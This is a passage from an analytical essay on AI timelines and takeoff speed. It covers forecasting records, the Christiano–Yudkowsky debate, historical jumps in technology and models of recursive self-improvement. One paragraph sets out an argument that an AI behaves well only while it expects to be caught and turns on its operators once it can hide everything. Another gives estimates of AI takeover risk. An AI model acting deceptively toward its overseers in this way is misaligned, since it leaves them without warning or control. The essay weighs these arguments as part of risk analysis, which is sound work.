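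The 90th percentile is a lower bar than the top experts, which should make the panel's date earlier than the one for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but the other conditions should make it later. A single occupation could delay the milestone, even one that people mostly do in person, such as judging court cases. A company might keep a qualifying system to itself or charge too much for it, and the panel might take years to agree. The panellists also had to allow for wars, regulation and deliberate slowdowns, whereas the AI Futures Project assumed no substantial slowdown.

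If release, price and agreement add five years and the last few occupations add another five, Top-Expert-Dominating AI at the end of 2027 would mean AGI by the panel's definition at the end of 2037. That is twelve years before 2050, and earlier than the date by which experts gave it a 25% chance. Even with this fairly generous allowance, the definition explains less than half of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The survey's timing may explain some of the rest, since it closed before METR's assessment and most of the year's mathematical results.

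The panel's forecasts for METR's benchmark also suggest a real disagreement, because everyone was predicting the same measurement. The median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Experts expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. Their dates for AGI were about 20 and 19 years later, respectively. These gaps suggest that panellists see good performance on a day's programming as an early step, although the difference between two medians isn't a forecast of the gap itself. Even if AI passes that step years earlier than they forecast, they could still be right that the remaining jobs take much longer.

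### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the scenario's one-year takeoff would take about 18 months. By July, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to 16 months.

Progress relative to the forecast varied widely around this average. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon matched the pace in one version of the forecast and was two-thirds of the pace in another. The two versions differ because the graph originally published with the scenario contained an error.

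A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The objection is serious because this boost drives the scenario's takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the shortfall mainly to having since lowered their estimate of the early-2025 boost. By November, judging by METR's figures, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two estimates use different methods, which may explain part of the reversal.

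Their own forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The first row below is for the stricter superhuman coder, and the others are for Automated Coder. The April 2026 medians come from the AI Futures Project.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The dates moved later in December 2025 more because of corrections to the model than because of new evidence. The old version did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help before it could fully automate coding. The dates moved earlier in April 2026, mostly because progress was faster than Lifland and colleagues had expected, and in August they reported that their dates had become slightly earlier again. Because the dates have shifted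 by more than a year within a few months, they are not precise to the nearest quarter.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

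Todd was more bullish than most but still greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI to solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd attributes his early errors mainly to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

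This record is a reason to expect the panel's dates to move earlier, but it covers benchmarks and revenue much better than it covers whole jobs. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

Political forecasts have an even weaker record. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. The AI Futures Project's dates for 2027 depend on the political forecast that companies and governments won't deliberately slow AI down.

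## Whether weaker AI changes the world first

Forecasts of superhuman AI in 2027 or 2028 leave weaker AI little time to transform the economy first. Christiano's 2018 essay argued that weaker AI would have time to do so. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021, starting a written debate that other researchers joined and that lasted into November. Astral Codex Ten traces the disagreement back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that the change would be gradual.

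### Christiano's argument

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that someone will build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make. He thinks the weaker AI would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the stronger AI would.

Christiano also thinks someone will pay for weaker AI. Suppose a company can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, because the investors would have collected six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to weaker and earlier systems, so the effects should spread out over years. He expects deployment to speed up gradually too, because current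 AI spreads slowly, very powerful AI would spread quickly, and the AI in between should take an intermediate time.

Later in the debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the generalisations behind this. Christiano is surprised by giant jumps in fields where many people are already making slow, steady progress, and he expects valuable fields to attract many people. He says these claims usually hold, but not always. Together they imply that transformative AI will come from a crowded field, and he agreed that his view depends on something like that.

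Human evolution is the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but almost none of the effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, and that qualities nobody is optimising often change abruptly. But AI companies are trying to make their systems as useful as possible, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

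### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems come first but thinks this shows very little. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he points out that an almost critical nuclear reactor existed about an hour before the first critical one. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He sees no reason why 95% of a technology should have even 10% of its effect, and asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

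Yudkowsky's main example of a threshold is self-improvement. Christiano had written that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons is larger or smaller than the last by a constant factor. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would fall to about 45 if the factor is 0.999, or grow to about 22 billion if it is 1.001.

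The comparison shows that a tiny change in design can have a huge effect, but it doesn't rule out a warning. Below the threshold, each neutron starts a chain that dies out after an average of 10 neutrons at a multiplication factor of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Anyone measuring those chains could see the threshold approaching. Their warning time would depend on how fast the factor rises, and the two men argued about that mostly from intuition.

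Another of Yudkowsky's thresholds is the point at which an AI no longer expects to be caught if it acts against its operators. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions would still expect to be caught, so it would choose to behave well. A slightly more capable one that could hide everything might act at once, and the weaker system's good behavior would have given the operators no warning.

His other main argument is that laws and habits keep weaker AI out of most of the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would save almost no time when approval took months. Flawless translation wouldn't remove the other barriers to trade, migration or hiring abroad. World output also comes from so many activities, each with its own bottlenecks, that a breakthrough in one barely raises it. He therefore expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI could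 bypass the human economy altogether.

Yudkowsky thinks Christiano explains away human evolution, the only known case of a large jump in general ability. He argues that evolution turned an ancestor much like a chimpanzee into a human with fairly few genetic changes, so some small changes in design must add a great deal of general ability. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, saw no strong evidence of a fundamental change in the brain's "software", as opposed to larger brains and gradually stronger selection for thought, communication and culture. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the brain, that shows only that such a jump is possible. AI might still develop differently and spend years at intermediate levels of ability.

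### What investors would pay for

The investment argument supports a weaker conclusion than Christiano wanted. Suppose the AI that could take over the world costs $100 billion to train, so the weaker one before it costs $50 billion. Its investors break even if it makes $50 billion in six months, a rate of $100 billion a year, or about 0.1% of world output. Even if customers gained ten times as much as the investors, output would be only about 1% higher. The weaker AI could therefore be a good investment years before the stronger one while growth stayed close to Yudkowsky's 5%. Yudkowsky made a similar point, imagining a superhuman translator that sells very well for six months and doesn't come close to doubling world output.

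He also doubted that investors have enough foresight to smooth out AI investment. In September 2021, share prices were swinging over troubles at Evergrande, a Chinese property company, that he had read about weeks earlier. He asked why AI investment should be earlier and smoother if financial markets react late despite all their traders. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky record that the wider market had fallen only 1.5% between Friday and Tuesday, after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks. Yudkowsky conceded that a move of about 2% was close to noise, but he thought the swings in prices more closely tied to Evergrande were not.

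A better test of whether investment prevents jumps came up in November. A system called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from far less experience than earlier systems. By one estimate, its predecessor would have needed four times as much. Yudkowsky at first thought this might falsify Christiano's view. Christiano replied that few people had worked on the problem, and that progress on it had probably been two- to fourfold in earlier years anyway. Yudkowsky then asked why the last step to AGI couldn't come from a similarly neglected area. Christiano answered that anything close to transformative AI would get far more investment than language models got in 2021, and that a big application that came from a clever insight in a field with few researchers would seriously challenge his view.

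The leading systems of 2026 descend from those language models, so the crowded field has stayed ahead so far. Todd finds that the four sources of progress he identified in early 2025 have all kept working: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and better software for agents. But investment hasn't kept the pace of progress steady. METR estimates that models from Anthropic, one of the best-funded companies in the most crowded part of the field, are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025.

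### How often technologies jump

The most systematic evidence on jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). It covers 38 trends in areas such as ship size, bridge length and chess. At each new data point, the researchers compared the actual advance with what the earlier trend predicted, and stated the difference in years of progress. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

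The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, in 20 of the 38 trends. Thirty-nine of those jumps exceeded a century. Many of the earlier trends were too noisy or sparse for a jump to mean much, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly broke the pattern. Ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century in at least one trend. They include the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the Pyramid of Djoser.

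Whether that makes large jumps rare depends on how one counts them.

| What one counts | Share with a clear jump of more than a century |
|---|---|
| Trends that had at least one | 32% |
| Total progress in a trend, on average | 14% |
| New data points in a trend, on average | 1.4% |
| Years in a trend, on average | 0.1% |

Because the question is whether AI will reach some important level gradually or in a leap, the 14% is more relevant than the yearly figure, which makes a jump sound almost impossible. The 14% is probably too high for ordinary technologies, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But they covered only part of the history of some trends, so they may have missed a few jumps.

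The details support Christiano more than the totals do. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the 16 trends in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, while the other 22 trends had an average of 0.7. Jumps seem less common in measures closer to what people want. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power per kilogram, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to blow things up. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

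Some of the jumps also fit Yudkowsky's picture of thresholds. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, and more quickly than ships, but they couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they managed this in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. Sharp changes in the rate of progress also occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often the start of faster progress rather than a single lucky advance.

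Go was not among the 38 trends, but the two men discussed it at length. Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero was about five or six years ahead of that trend, then recalculated and settled on about ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He still thought the jump was possible mainly because so few people had worked on Go.

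Yudkowsky thought the study was irrelevant because bridge lengths have no visible connection to how intelligence scales. Cotra defended it in a later session of the debate. She said its only assumption is that people are trying hard to improve both bridges and AI, and that it measures how often such efforts produce a trick that beats everything before it. She added that the first aeroplane wasn't a jump in anything travellers cared about, such as cost per mile. Christiano thinks AI has already reached the stage equivalent to that first flight.

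Shulman took a middle position, which has held up well. He expected progress to accelerate enormously as AI helped to build better AI, but without a giant leap from any one algorithm. Such a leap at the same time would be a separate and very unlikely event. The study provides evidence about how likely that leap is, but little about the acceleration, because the ships and bridges it examined could not design their own successors.

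### Smooth ability, uneven effects

Even if AI's abilities rise smoothly, its effects may not. Yudkowsky's example is a driverless car that handles only 99% of road situations, which makes it "economically almost worthless". Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 5% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. This effect may explain part of the steep rise in Remote Labor Index scores during 2026, since the index counts only whole projects.

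But different kinds of work don't all have 100 steps or the same tolerance for mistakes. If AI crosses the threshold for each kind at a different time, its effect on the whole economy grows much more gradually than its effect on any single job. The effects would come close together only if one obstacle held back most work, such as AI's inability to learn on the job or a legal requirement that a person take responsibility. Both obstacles exist, and nobody knows how much of the economy each one holds back.

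Smooth progress can also cross the range of human ability so quickly that it looks like a jump. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives Go as an example. Within about a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. By Christiano's numbers, the AI that beat its first professional was already within one or two stones of the strongest players, so even at the old rate of one stone a year, AI would have caught up with them in a year or two. If human experts in other fields are equally close in skill, AI could surprise people even if its progress stays on trend.

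### The one bet they settled on

Despite this disagreement, Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named some outcomes that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including average programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single model, and a four-year doubling of output before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first two either. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could collect any winnings only shortly before the end of the world. Cotra suggested betting on how many benchmark trends would break upward within two or three years. Yudkowsky feared that he and Christiano would both base their predictions on the same recent data and agree.

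Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. They each estimated the probability that an AI built before the contest would earn a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) puts Christiano's estimate at less than 8% and Yudkowsky's at more than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests.

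The gold came in July 2025, at the last opportunity. OpenAI announced that its model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google DeepMind announced its own gold two days later in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Willison notes that both systems scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth, which is usually the hardest. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

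Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Had no AI won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one. Even the two-to-one figure is generous, because Christiano had written in advance that neither man had thought carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable not to update much. Both had considered a gold medal unlikely, so the result counts against both men's expectations for mathematics.

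It is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano pointed out that few people had worked on theorem proving, that it mattered little to the economy and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there wouldn't contradict his claims about crowded, valuable fields. Still, he expected to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50% if Yudkowsky won, but by less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems.

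How AI won gold may be more informative than the medal itself. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had mainly worried about a traditional theorem prover getting lucky in an easy year. OpenAI instead won with a language model that wrote ordinary proofs and wasn't built specifically for mathematics. Christiano also wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

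### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Christiano now expects very powerful AI much sooner than he did in 2022, when he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. On 16 November 2026, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers go at full speed. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

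Paul Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is increasingly automating its own development. He sees "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

If superintelligence arrived in November 2027 and output then began to double every year, takeoff would count as fast by the 2018 test unless output had already doubled since November 2023. After three years of growth at about 3% a year, doubling by then would require 83% growth in the fourth year. Takeoff could still count as slow if superintelligence took years to affect the economy.

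This is less of a reversal than it seems. Christiano always gave fast takeoff a substantial chance, and he raised that chance long before this interview. The mechanism he now describes is closer to Shulman's, in which many improvements feed into each other, than to a sudden leap from one insight. His view of the date has changed most, and that change also makes a fast result by the output test more likely. But in 2021 he said he would find it very surprising if AI went quickly from improving itself far more slowly than people could improve it to running away within a year. He now treats something close to that as a serious possibility.

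Others expect weaker AI to have much more time to change the world. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### What the years since 2021 have supported

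As Christiano predicted, AI has been useful for years without yet being superhuman across the board. In 2021, Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 had very few applications and that nobody had yet seen AI more general than its shallow pattern-matching but less general than human thought. The systems of 2026 look a lot like that intermediate kind. They write software, prove famous theorems, and earn companies billions, but they still fail at much of what an ordinary employee does. Yudkowsky had allowed that such systems might "hang around for a few years", so their existence doesn't refute him, but his account gave much less reason to expect them than Christiano's did.

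Yudkowsky's predictions about the economy have held up better. Output is still growing at an ordinary rate, even though AI can now do things that most people in 2021 would have expected to transform the economy. His scepticism about how people would respond also looks reasonable. Christiano's essay predicted that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world where crazy things were already happening and everyone was probably "freaking out". Yudkowsky compared this to Covid, when the world was alarmed but rich countries stopped rushing to build vaccine factories once they had enough vaccines for themselves. Christiano now says that AI companies' security is too weak to prevent theft, and that their risk assessment probably isn't good enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

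How much the ordinary growth figures count against Christiano depends on when superintelligence arrives, which nobody knows. If it is a year away, Yudkowsky was right that weaker AI would not transform the economy first. If it is fourteen years away, both of them would have expected the growth seen in 2026, and a four-year doubling of economic output could still come first. There is no evidence yet on whether the final stage contains a threshold like a nuclear reactor's, because no AI has been able to improve itself without people.

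## Whether automated AI research can outrun the economy

The main reason to expect superhuman AI before a boom in output is the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the better software yields better AI researchers. New factories and power stations take years to build, but new software can run on chips that already exist. If the loop keeps speeding itself up without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. The argument that this could outrun the economy has four premises:

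1. AI can take over AI research before it can take over most other work.
2. AI research then goes much faster on a fixed stock of chips.
3. The gains carry over from AI research to ability in general.
4. All this takes less time than the economy needs to adjust.

### Taking over AI research first

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines AI research as automatable once AI on its own can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company could reach that point and still employ its researchers. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this a reluctant view.

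Some evidence suggests that automated AI research could outrun the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Beating researchers on most individual decisions is still far from running a research programme. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

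One reader told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people who use AI every day in real jobs see nothing like recursive self-improvement. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) largely agrees. He thinks AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that well-defined coding tasks are a tiny part of the economy. But recursive self-improvement only requires AI to become good at AI research, where he thinks many results are easy to check.

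A few tasks that only people can do might still hold everything up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as many tasks that all contribute to the result. If AI can do a share *α* of them, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

where *σ* measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 6-fold when AI does half the tasks and about 370-fold when it does 90%. A shortage of human labour therefore needn't prevent a very large speed-up, even if AI can't do everything.

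Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work in research. At that rate, five doublings would leave about 1% of that work. This assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, which is doubtful for work that depends on judgement.

### When the loop accelerates

Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power produces. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far.

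Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. At *r* = 2, that is 1.4 times as much work. But after each doubling, twice as many AI researchers are available, so if they work twice as fast in total, the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. At *r* = 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.7 times as much work, and the larger workforce needs 1.35 times as long. Once AI does the research, progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

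The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years 2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 year 8 months |

Economists usually write the underlying model as

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *E*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is software efficiency, *E* is current research effort and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Then *r* = *λ*/*β*, and each doubling takes 2^(*λ*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. At *r* = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before if *λ* is 1, and 0.84 times as long if *λ* is 0.5. Duplication makes the acceleration gentler, but the threshold for acceleration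 is still *r* = 1.

Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 21 months at *r* = 2. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such runaway growth is harder to achieve than these models suggest, because the time each cycle of the loop takes must shrink rapidly towards zero. In the example, the eleventh doubling would take six days. A company that needs weeks to train and test each new model couldn't sustain that pace, though its progress might still be faster than exponential.

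A loop with *r* below 1 can also produce large gains, because automation may begin with a large jump in research effort. Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year, automation immediately makes research ten times faster, and *r* is only 0.7. Progress then slows, but it takes about 20 months to fall back to its old pace. By then efficiency has risen about 200-fold, compared with sixfold at the old pace. Whether AI research outruns the economy may therefore depend as much on the size of the initial jump as on *r*.

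### Estimates of *r*

If efficiency has grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so forecasters can estimate *r* from the years when people did nearly all the research. Forethought published two of the best-known estimates, one by Eth and Davidson and one by Davidson and Houlden. Epoch AI's estimates are in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli compares these estimates with a new one and with an older one that Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues based on computer chess.

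| Estimate | Based on | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

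Most of the ranges extend to both sides of 1, so the data can't settle whether the loop would accelerate or fizzle out.

The measurements behind these numbers are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort partly by counting papers on language processing, which misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. They also tried using OpenAI's staff and computing power, and those figures imply an *r* of about 0.96, half their estimate from papers. But this measure leaves out academic research effort, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise *r*.

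The model comes from studies of whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years. It also treats a smarter researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computing students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

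Tadepalli's own model therefore separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the efficiency with which it does them. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Without more efficiency, AI that can do more tasks just divides the same chips among more tasks. In simulations that drew the inputs from ranges of plausible values, both conditions held 49% of the time, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations and is also harder to measure. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth, which would separately give values of *r* from about 0.1 to 1.4.

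The lowest of those values comes from research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that most gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale. They accounted for a gain of 6,930-fold, but only about 2.6-fold of it would have helped small models as much as large ones. If new algorithms need larger training runs to pay off, a loop on fixed chips has much less to work with. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

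capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing.

### The strength of today's loop

These estimates of *r* mostly concern what happens after AI takes over research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the present loop, which still includes people, can already sustain its own acceleration. They multiply *r* by how much a more capable AI adds to research effort and by how much improved algorithms add to capability. The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

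Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 and estimate the effect of algorithms on capability from the Epoch Capabilities Index. On those figures, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to be self-sustaining. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive over that period, as its staff estimated, each point added about 9%. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably not self-sustaining then.

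It may have become stronger since. Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 12 in October, three times the April figure. Taken at face value, that tripling would meet the 15% threshold if the index had risen by less than about seven points. But research also depends on computing power, and if labour supplies only a third of research effort, the index could have risen by little more than two points at most. Both calculations are weak evidence because they rely on an informal staff poll.

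### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power. In a standard model, doubling the labour without adding chips would then raise research effort by only 26%. At *r* = 2, the next doubling of efficiency would take 1.4 times as much work, but research effort would be only 1.26 times as high, so progress would slow. Progress would accelerate only if *r* exceeded 3. Adjusting for the limit on chips divides all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates by three, which puts them all below 1.

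That calculation assumes moderate substitution between labour and chips. Extra AI labour helps more if careful planning can replace many experiments, and hardly at all if every good idea needs a large training run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace labour with compute. They examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024, as wages rose relative to the price of compute. In their first model, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. On that estimate, companies were replacing labour with compute easily, so a software intelligence explosion would be plausible.

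Their other model counts experiments close to the size of the largest training runs instead of raw compute. Although compute got cheaper, these experiments grew so fast that each one became more expensive relative to wages, and companies kept paying for them. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that extra labour is nearly useless without more experiments. In this model, an intelligence explosion would require conditions under which human researchers alone could already have caused one.

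Choosing between the models is hard because there are only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year and final training runs about 10%. A constant error wouldn't change the results, but a ratio that shifted over the decade could badly distort them, especially in the second model.

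Even if chips limit research, the limit might be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula in which labour and compute are mild complements. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. Progress could not accelerate endlessly, but a decade of it would still take only four months, at least until ideas became harder to find.

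No later study seems to have settled the matter. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

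### From AI research to general ability

An AI could become very good at improving AI software without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would show up first in fields where computers can check the results, such as mathematics and software.

A narrow loop could also stall. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed by less than half. Some improvements also have fixed limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", after which the parts AI can't yet improve hold back progress.

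For a year and a half, Patel argued that AI's inability to learn on the job limited its usefulness, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks current AI is narrow, and complains that it can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. But he expects AI that is unusually good at AI research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

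Patel's forecast is demanding if the chips stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite historical growth of at least fourfold a year in training compute and about threefold a year in algorithmic efficiency. Over six years, those rates multiply effective compute about three million times, or between 21 and 22 doublings. To match that in one year on fixed chips, software efficiency would have to double every 17 days on average. The forecast therefore seems to need growth in computing power as well, or progress that effective compute doesn't capture.

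Cindy Wu objected that the hard part of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can improve on without gaming them. Patel replied that good measures already exist, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for writing and images.

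Data is a harder problem for Patel. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, than better designs did. Patel takes this as good news for automation, because the main improvements came from filtering text and generating synthetic examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. Ho and Whitfill, by contrast, think a large role for data quality could make an explosion less likely. Patel's reading is plausible for pre-training, but learning to run a shop or treat a patient may require records of people doing those jobs, or practice at doing them.

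### The case for economic effects first

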